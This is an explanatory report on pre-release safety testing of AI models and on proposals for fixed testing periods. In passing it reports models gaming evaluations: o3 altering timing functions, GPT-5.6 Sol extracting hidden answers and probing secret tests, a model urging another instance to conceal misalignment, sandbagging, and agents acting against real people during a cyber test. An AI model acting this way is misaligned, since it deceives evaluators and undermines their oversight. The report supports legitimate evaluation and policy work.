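# Fixed schedules for pre-release safety evaluation of AI models, and the pressure to shorten them

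## What pre-release safety evaluation is and who carries it out

Pre-release safety evaluation is the testing of an AI model for dangerous abilities, unsafe behaviour and weak safeguards before the developer, the company that trained the model, releases it. The evaluator may be the developer's own staff, an outside organisation or a government body. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The British government's testing body, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), had begun similar work by February 2024. People disagree about how much time this testing should get and whether anyone should fix that time in advance.

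### What evaluators test for

Lists of the risks worth testing for are similar. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with GPT-6.2 Astra, has chapters on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and safeguards.

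Cyber tests measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network for this purpose and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI used versions without the public product's guardrails against cyberattacks, and it stressed that the results are a lower bound on the model's abilities.

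For biological and chemical misuse, evaluators try to measure uplift, which is how much more a bad actor could do with the model than without it. Some tests are sets of questions, such as the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Others imitate laboratory work. In one, Sequitur Research had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, in simulation, and design checks on the result (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). OpenAI has also had panels of experts try their own scenarios on a version that answers any request, then score how much it would help a novice.

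Autonomy tests measure how much a model can do without a person steering it. METR, a non-profit research group, reports the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers self-replication and other abilities that a model would need to evade human control.

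Deception is harder to test, because the evaluator has to predict what a model will do, not just establish what it can do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* sets out three methods. Staff write fixed tests for failures they already know about, such as a model concealing the obstacle that kept it from finishing a job. They watch how models behave during training and in the company's own work. They also give AI "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which the model misbehaves. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and not always better. OpenAI found that models with a strong habit of reasoning about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Still, models that scored better in the tests tended to do better in real use. Rare failures may also take prolonged observation to detect.

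In safeguard tests, evaluators act as hostile users and try to get past the model's defences, which include the refusals it learned in training and separate filters that screen its inputs and outputs. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but for some kinds of malicious request, the expert effort needed to find them differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

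### Who does the testing

AI companies do much of the testing themselves, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Their staff have the model first and know it best, but they are also evaluating their own firm's work, which is the main reason for bringing in outside evaluators.

OpenAI uses outsiders in several ways. Some organisations run tests of their own design: METR on autonomy, SecureBio on biology, Irregular on cybersecurity, and Apollo Research on scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions). Individual specialists try the model on tasks from their own field. Outsiders sometimes review OpenAI's methods instead of repeating its experiments. They did this for gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and retrain, because few groups outside the big laboratories have the infrastructure to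 simulate the worst a malicious user could do with it. That review took several weeks. The organisations sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI offers them payment that does not depend on the results, and it reviews and approves what they publish.

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four groups work inside the company. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and says they may see checkpoints, source code and training data, among other things. Apollo's team of six has four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged. These first assessments concern models in training and internal use, so their timetable need not match any one model's launch date.

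The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the newer agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and reported that it had no permanent leader and no longer published its research. CAISI has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for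 Super Intelligence, but its agreements with developers use the old name.

According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release, and developers use its findings to strengthen their safeguards. The British system is voluntary, so AISI depends on developers' goodwill. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that the responsible minister defended this system but declined to rule out legislation. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (September 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models, but AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 moved the government towards a larger role. But the testing framework the White House finalised in August is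 also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had not published it.

### One model from access to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of one outside evaluator's work on it. Other evaluators of the model may have had more or less time.

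SecureBio got access on 26 October. An outside evaluator at this stage receives a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from one point in its training, which may differ from the version the public eventually gets. The same checkpoint can also come with different safeguards. SecureBio had one variant with the separate biological filters switched off, one with no biological safeguards, and some with the full protections of the public product. Evaluators can design their tests long before they get access, as AISI did with its simulated network, but they can't run them on the new model until then.

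Next, the evaluators connect the model to their tools and check that everything works. For hacking tests, they also have to seal the test environment off from the outside world. Sealing it off has become a serious job. In the summer of 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and in October it said it still had security work to do.

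Once the model runs properly, testers can begin elicitation, which means trying to get the model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools, further training or longer runs. Without it, a low score may only mean that the tester didn't try very hard. AISI has found that its measurements of a model's ability change when it raises the limit on computing power per attempt.

The scored test runs come next, and an evaluator with enough computing power can save a lot of time by doing them in parallel. Twelve runs of 15 hours each would take more than a week one after another, but less than a day side by side. Biology and cyber testers can also work at the same time.

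Evaluators can read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did, only after test runs have produced them. Reading them is slow, but it matters because a model can reach a correct final answer by a bad method. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that an agent's flight booking, for example, may look right even though the agent made a huge mistake along the way. A score alone can also hide cheating, and in July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

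SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after it got access. The most consequential was that an early variant of the model, tested with the separate filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. Earlier OpenAI models had refused such requests under the same condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the task. SecureBio received updated launch-candidate configurations on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

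The variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests all along, so the gap was in an inner layer of defence and a member of the public would probably not have run into it. SecureBio had to find the gap before OpenAI could fix it, and could retest only after the fix. Of the 18 days between access and final report, only the last seven came after the launch-candidate configurations arrived. Every variant used the same underlying checkpoint, so October's measurements of the model's capabilities should still hold for the released model. If OpenAI had retrained the model, SecureBio would have had to repeat those measurements too.

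OpenAI's own testing led to a similar correction. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company as saying that it adjusted the model's refusals for high-risk requests after seeing a drop in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards.

The release decision comes next, and in principle it waits on all the earlier steps. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties the decision to risk levels. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. (GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for biology and chemistry and for AI self-improvement, and Critical, the top level, for cybersecurity.) The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards. Company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.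 Outside evaluators contribute evidence but have no vote, so a late finding will delay a launch only if the leadership chooses to wait.

### Internal use, selected partners, the public

A model often goes into use in stages, and public release is the last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and external deployment can begin with a small group of customers. A testing schedule could end at any of these points.

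Internal use carries its own risks. Employees can connect the model to the wider internet and to the company's messages and code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same OpenAI post. OpenAI therefore introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra; its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* lists the evaluation among the new precautions. OpenAI had recently seen limited internal use of a long-running model expose failures that the pre-deployment tests had missed, as its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes. It paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. A schedule that counts back from the public launch doesn't cover this period, when a model may already be in use inside the company. OpenAI's *Towards safety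 cases for frontier AI training* proposes an even earlier check, requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) continues.

Release to selected partners falls in between. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 with partners and kept testing it while working towards broader availability. This stage gives evaluators more time before public release, but some outsiders already have the model, and the stage may be short. In November 2026 OpenAI restricted its most capable cybersecurity model to vetted security teams, and two weeks later it put models with comparable capabilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*.

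### The case for a fixed schedule

Developers and evaluators want different things from an evaluation schedule. A developer wants a predictable date, because customers and staff plan around a launch and rivals keep working in the meantime. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI said it was hurt competitively by its pause in September 2026, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work. Evaluators want enough time, and reports in 2025 that testing periods had shrunk to days gave them reason to worry that they wouldn't get it. They also have no obvious point at which to stop, since another week might always reveal another ability or another way past the safeguards. A fixed schedule is supposed to help both by giving the developer a date in advance and the evaluators a period that nobody can cut when a competitor launches early.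 How well this arrangement serves safety depends largely on what evaluators would find with more days.

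## What more testing time finds

Whether another week would help an evaluator depends on what they are short of. Test runs are the easiest thing to speed up, because an evaluator can pay for more computing power and do more of them at once. But extra machines won't shorten a single long run, because each step an AI agent takes depends on the result of the last. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, takes about 15 hours to break into AISI's simulated network.

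Money also does little to shorten the wait for a developer's answers. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, in November 2025, it sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November and got answers to the most critical ones on 10 November. METR's conclusions relied on those answers. For example, OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities and had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve the model's performance. METR did not independently verify these assurances.

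Designing new tests can take longer than any of this. At the time of that evaluation, METR had very few tasks that would take a skilled person more than 20 hours, and it was still building more. A review period that begins when the evaluator gets the model is often too short to design a new test and have it ready in time.

### How many clean runs are enough

Evaluators often want to show that a model doesn't do something, such as deleting files it has no permission to touch. Clean runs, however many there are, can only put an upper limit on how often the model plausibly does it, and can't prove that it never will.

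If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p with 95% confidence is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. If the true failure rate were any higher, 300 runs would all be clean less than 5% of the time.

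A 1% bound may not be very reassuring, because a model that does a million such jobs could fail 10,000 times and that would still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs.

Suppose each run takes 16 hours. With 20 running in parallel, 300 runs take 10 days. With 100 in parallel they take two days, so five times the computing power saves eight days. Then somebody has to read the transcripts. At two hours each, 300 transcripts take 600 hours, or four weeks for five people who each manage 30 productive hours a week. Starting before the last run finishes saves them only a few days. At the same pace, 3,000 transcripts would take them 40 weeks.

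An evaluator could save time by hiring more readers, if it can find people who know what to look for and whom the developer will trust with an unreleased model. It could also have an AI model read the transcripts first, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A monitor built on GPT-5 screened 385 runs for cheating and flagged 27, and staff then read those and confirmed 14. At two hours a transcript (the pace assumed above, not METR's figure), five people would have needed about five weeks to read all 385 and about two days to read the 27.

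The monitor saves several weeks of reading, but it misses some misbehaviour. When METR tested it on examples of cheating it had already collected from other models, the monitor caught 95% of them. It caught only 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. If a monitor misses about a fifth of failures, 300 runs without a flag give as much evidence as about 237 runs read perfectly, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.3%. That is a small increase for the time saved. But the calculation requires a known miss rate, which isn't available for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

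Evaluators also cannot rely on automatic scores alone for long tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on METR tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the scored successes illegitimate. Those runs probably also produce some of the longest transcripts.

### When the bound fails

The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 300 runs are 10 tasks repeated 30 times each, and whether the model fails depends entirely on the task. The evaluator then has only 10 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 26%. Most real test sets fall between this case and full independence.

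Failures can be more common on some tasks than on others, as in METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. According to OpenAI's summary in the *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, METR detected attempted "reward hacking" in roughly 1% of all task attempts. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. On one task, which was to speed up an operation on a graphics chip, the model succeeded in tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts. In some attempts, it altered the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny running time. An evaluator without that task could have run many more attempts on the others and still judged o3's reward hacking to be much less serious. If failures cluster like this, extra time is better spent on new tasks than on repeating old ones.

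The bound also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will pass whether there are 300 runs or 3,000, but the result bounds its failure rate only in tests it recognises, not in use. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could probably tell fairly easily when it was working on a METR task. To check for sandbagging, METR examined 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, both with the monitor and by hand. It found no sign that the model had considered underperforming, but said it might not have found direct evidence even if the model had been doing so.

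The problem has since become harder. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, reasoning substantially about its test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in internal use, including attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR was somewhat reassured that most of the bad behaviour was open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would have to ask whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. An extra fortnight with the model wouldn't settle this, because according to METR the answer requires deep access to the developer's internal systems and can't be found through traditional pre-deployment evaluation.

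### What METR could do in the time it had

METR has evaluated more OpenAI models before release than most outside groups, and the time it got has varied. It received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack compilation by miclchen, gives about a week for METR's work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three weeks for GPT-5 in the summer of 2025. METR had 15 days for o3 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it listed the kinds of access it had but not the number of days. Another tester, SecureBio, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen.

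METR's clearest complaint about the limits of short testing periods came in 2024 and concerned o1, OpenAI's first line of reasoning models. METR said it could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' abilities in the time it had. Small improvements to the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable. More time would plausibly have led to a higher score, but METR couldn't tell how much higher.

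METR stated different limits for its o3 evaluation the next year. It had worked with earlier checkpoints, and OpenAI had shared some internal results to help METR interpret its findings. METR put o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half and didn't think the model posed significant catastrophic risks. But it noted that sandbagging wouldn't necessarily show in the model's outputs, and that testing a model only after training gives limited assurance about safety. It suggested, among other things, testing during development and allowing for known gaps in elicitation. Extra days before launch would help with those gaps, but they wouldn't let anyone test the model during training.

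METR's access improved after that. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning. The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. METR also got answers to its first "assurance checklist", the forerunner of the questions it sent about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a version it calls "railfree". METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, and it says OpenAI's review of its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol did not change its conclusions.

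A two-week evaluation can include much less usable testing time, meaning time with working access to a version close enough to the one released, as the dated log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows. METR received early checkpoints on 4 and 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint's results and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November and published the final report on 19 November. All the results in the final report date from after the bug notice, except where METR clearly refers to an early checkpoint. METR therefore had at most one week of usable testing time, and only two days of it came before the preliminary report.

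### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol measurement

METR's June 2026 result for GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that good measurement is not mainly a matter of time. To estimate the model's time horizon, METR gave it over 100 coding tasks that take people anything from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests.

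When cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual method, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. When cheating counted as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. When METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but METR then had no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

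Counting cheating as success had made much less difference seven months earlier. It raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes, compared with an increase of at least 24-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol.

More runs on the same tasks would have narrowed the intervals somewhat, but METR would not have known which way of scoring was right. Tasks with fewer loopholes for the model to exploit might have helped. Closing loopholes also takes time, but designers can do much of that work before a new model arrives. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An evaluator can sometimes answer the safety question without a good measurement if the model is far enough from the danger level.

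That margin matters more as models improve. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. They were evaluating public models and had no launch deadline, so some of the difficulty clearly lies in the tests themselves.

### Trying harder on each attempt

Evaluators can also spend extra time on elicitation, though the value of that time depends on how quickly the returns diminish. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed the model up to 32 million tokens (small chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, the highest budget METR had used up to then. The model made use of these tokens, but its performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million. METR concluded that a higher budget was unlikely to help.

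This result comes from one model on one set of software tasks in 2025. A newer model that can stay on track for longer might keep improving well past that point. The token limit also affects the schedule, because a model that keeps working for longer makes each run longer, and adding machines can't offset that.

The scaffold made a bigger difference. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes with METR's standard scaffold, but the estimate was below one hour with OpenAI's own Codex scaffold. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't run both on exactly the same tasks. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different kind of work. METR also tried a simple alternative, which seemed to do worse than its standard scaffold too, but it had put much less work into the alternative. An evaluator who arrives with a well-tested scaffold therefore needs fewer days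 than one who has to develop it during the review.

Faulty tests can also hide a model's ability. METR read many of the failed runs by hand and found seven problematic tasks, some of which were ambiguous and some of which required things the agent couldn't do. Leaving them out raised the estimate from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR pointed out that this correction is biased, because checking only failed runs can only raise the score. The correction raised GPT-5's score by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models didn't change.

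Sometimes a version of the model that doesn't refuse questions helps testers more than extra days would. SecureBio compared an unreleased model with earlier ones on two biology tests. Two of the earlier models, Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, refused between 35% and 90% of the questions but did better than the new model on those they answered. A tester who counted refusals as wrong answers would have badly underestimated them. Testers might eventually get around the refusals with clever prompting, but a version without them would save that work.

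Further training is the kind of elicitation that takes the most work, since it needs special datasets and expert staff. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing a 2025 Financial Times report, said that OpenAI had done such training for misuse tests only on older and less capable models. OpenAI later did it for gpt-oss and changed the final training process in response to comments from outside reviewers, who had several weeks. A review of a few days would have left little time for such changes.

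### Doing more of the work earlier

In 2025, OpenAI responded to criticism that it gives testers too little time by pointing to efficiency gains from automated tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee had called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the model released to the public. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, The Decoder reports.

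METR's experience with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly supports OpenAI. METR could produce its main results within a week of the bug notice because its tasks, scaffold and monitor already existed. Its days with the earlier checkpoint were also useful, because that version's failures exposed the seven problematic tasks. Evaluators can find faults in their tests without the final model, but they need that model, or at least its final safeguards, to measure how often it refuses dangerous requests, as SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. The sensible division is to test abilities early, check later that they haven't changed, and keep the last days for whatever the developer altered late.

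Testing could also become continuous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to repeat periodically, regardless of what the companies were releasing. In October 2026 Anthropic went further by giving six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and asking whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment, which was central to the problem METR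 had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one of these longer assessments, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A test of a finished model would be unlikely to show this acceleration. METR also judged that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated it.

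Even so, 11 weeks and unusual access did not produce a precise answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusions. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people with an employee's access also get an employee's volume of documents, and will spend most of their capacity keeping up with them.

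A simpler argument against long reviews is that each extra day tends to find less. By the rule of three, 100 clean runs put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3%, 200 put it at 1.5%, and 300 put it at 1%. SecureBio reported its most consequential finding on GPT-6.2 Astra after only four days. But an evaluator with 18 days can report only what it found in that time, so a record made up mostly of short reviews will make early findings look typical. GPT-4 had a much longer review, and one of its testers told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in.

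## Minimum testing periods, maximum deadlines and release conditions

A rule that gives safety testing "a fixed 30 days" could set either a minimum period or a maximum deadline. Under a minimum, the developer can't release the model before day 30, even if the evaluators finish on day 18, which protects the evaluators from being rushed. Under a maximum, the evaluators must finish by day 30 or lose their chance to affect the release, and the developer can launch on day 18 if they are done by then. This protects the developer from evaluators who keep asking for more time. The US executive order of June 2026 sets a maximum, whereas the main proposals of November 2026 set minimums.

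A release condition replaces the date with a result or a completed task. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. In its example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure that consumers had no easy way to get that help. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. A condition doesn't fix how long testing takes, since a model might meet it in three days or never. Somebody also has to judge whether the model has met it, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

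Rules can combine a minimum or maximum testing period with a release condition. Under a 30-day minimum plus a condition, the developer can launch once 30 days have passed and the model has met the condition. A model that meets the condition on day 18 can launch on day 30, and one that meets it on day 45 can launch that day. Under a 30-day maximum plus a condition, the evaluators' hold on the release ends when the model meets the condition or after 30 days, whichever comes first. That is day 18 for the first model and day 30 for the second. The second model could then launch without having met the condition, unless the rule for unfinished reviews prevents it. A rule could also set both a minimum and a maximum, such as 20 and 40 days.

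Some existing guidance resembles a minimum testing period. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard that miclchen quotes alongside the code, gives the same figure for substantially novel systems. Both describe how long evaluators need, which isn't quite the same as forbidding a launch before a certain day. METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before its release on 7 August, but its active work took about three weeks and it shared preliminary results on 1 August. GPT-5 therefore meets the 20-day figure only if the count includes all business days from access to release, rather than just the days METR was working.

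### What the developer has to wait for

A minimum period also has to specify what the developer can't do until it ends. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for delaying broad release while letting research and investment continue. It compares AI models to medicines, which laboratories develop freely but must test before they reach pharmacies.

The comparison is weak in one respect, because an untested drug does little harm on a laboratory shelf, while a developer can use an unreleased model throughout its own systems. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes this point, and adds that merely storing a powerful model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, creates a risk of theft. AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* opposes delays to public release unless development and internal use slow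 down too. The group, which forecasts AI progress, would rather the public get a new model before its developer uses it for AI research, because society then has a better chance to respond.

### Wang's proposal for internal use

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), Anna Wang proposes a minimum testing period before internal use. A developer could not use a checkpoint internally for anything beyond safety testing until at least X calendar days after filing the checkpoint's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, and nobody can recover the weights from it. The developer can therefore prove later which model it filed and when, without handing the model over.

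A legislature would set X, which would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 because more capable models have problems that are harder to find in a short test. Wang's examples are models that work in swarms, carry out long tasks or have memory.

The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any checkpoint in it was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Even a checkpoint from the first stage of training could trigger the rule. A developer that claimed its model wasn't covered, and later found that it was, would face a penalty, which Wang doesn't specify. Models below an absolute level of capability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could let the developer use one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

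The developer could keep training the model during the wait. Wang considered blocking training of the next checkpoint as well, but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each one held up their training. Better training methods would also accumulate during the delay, so capabilities could jump when training resumed.

The waits can overlap, so the developer falls X days behind once, not again with every checkpoint. Suppose X is 10 and the developer files a new checkpoint every Monday. Each one becomes available ten days later, so once the first is available, the staff always have a checkpoint that is between 10 and 17 days old.

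### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei proposed a narrower restriction, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. He recommended it in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", published on 30 November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports. He wants Congress to make the wait compulsory. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

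Amodei is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models, which then do the same. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait is supposed to keep the process from running out of control and give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next.

Anthropic is trying a version of this on itself. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment and says the company may lengthen the period.

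Neither version restricts public release. Under a 60-day rule, a developer could finish a model on 1 March and put it on sale the next day, as long as its own researchers didn't use it for capability work until 30 April. The rule is easy to confuse with Anthropic's separate decisions to pause general releases of new frontier models and delay training its next one by at least six weeks. One part of the law Amodei wants is closer to a release condition. It would let a government agency block models that cross set thresholds without matching safeguards, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

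The waiting period also doesn't restrict most internal use. Wang's rule would bar the company from using a new checkpoint in its ordinary work as well as its research. Under Amodei's rule, employees could use the model for office work or customer support on its first day, and give it access to internal systems for that work. Many of the risks that METR associates with internal use would remain.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer lag, under which developers could do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The group's two main reasons are that the lag would postpone the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape its successor to serve its own goals, and that it would slow progress most if self-improvement turned out to be fast. People who expect slow self-improvement could also accept the rule,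 since they would expect it to make little difference. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they proved too complicated or too easy to abuse.

Much shorter waits may slow AI progress only a little. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers kept working with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

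The estimate comes from a single model of a very uncertain process, and it measures speed rather than the quality of testing. Sixty days would still be more than three times as long as the 18 days SecureBio had between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and submitting its final report. Evaluators would benefit only if they had access to the model during those 60 days, which a ban on using it for research doesn't guarantee.

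### The argument for a minimum

Supporters of a minimum testing period can argue that testing needs time, that developers won't allow enough of it unprompted, and that outsiders can check a date more easily than the quality of the testing. Each claim is plausible, but none is enough to show that a fixed number of days would make a model safer.

Testing needs time, as the long runs, the transcripts and the late discoveries about GPT-4 show, but a minimum can also force a developer to wait while nobody is testing anything. Waiting can help when other people are already examining the product, as happens with software packages. GitHub's Dependabot tool, which proposes updates to the packages a software project relies on, now waits at least three days after a new version appears. Help Net Security's *GitHub delays version updates so malware gets caught first* (2026) explains that in 21 widely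 reported attacks, somebody caught the malicious version within hours, so the waiting project doesn't have to do anything itself. Outsiders can't examine an unreleased AI model unless the developer gives them access, so waiting achieves little if the evaluators aren't at work.

GitHub also had evidence for a three-day delay, because the attacks it is meant to stop are usually detected within hours. A GitHub product manager concedes that the delay does little against backdoors that attackers leave dormant. Evaluators of AI models don't have comparable evidence for 10, 60 or 90 days. A longer wait may also reveal nothing about a model that behaves well in every test it recognises, which makes such a model more like a dormant backdoor.

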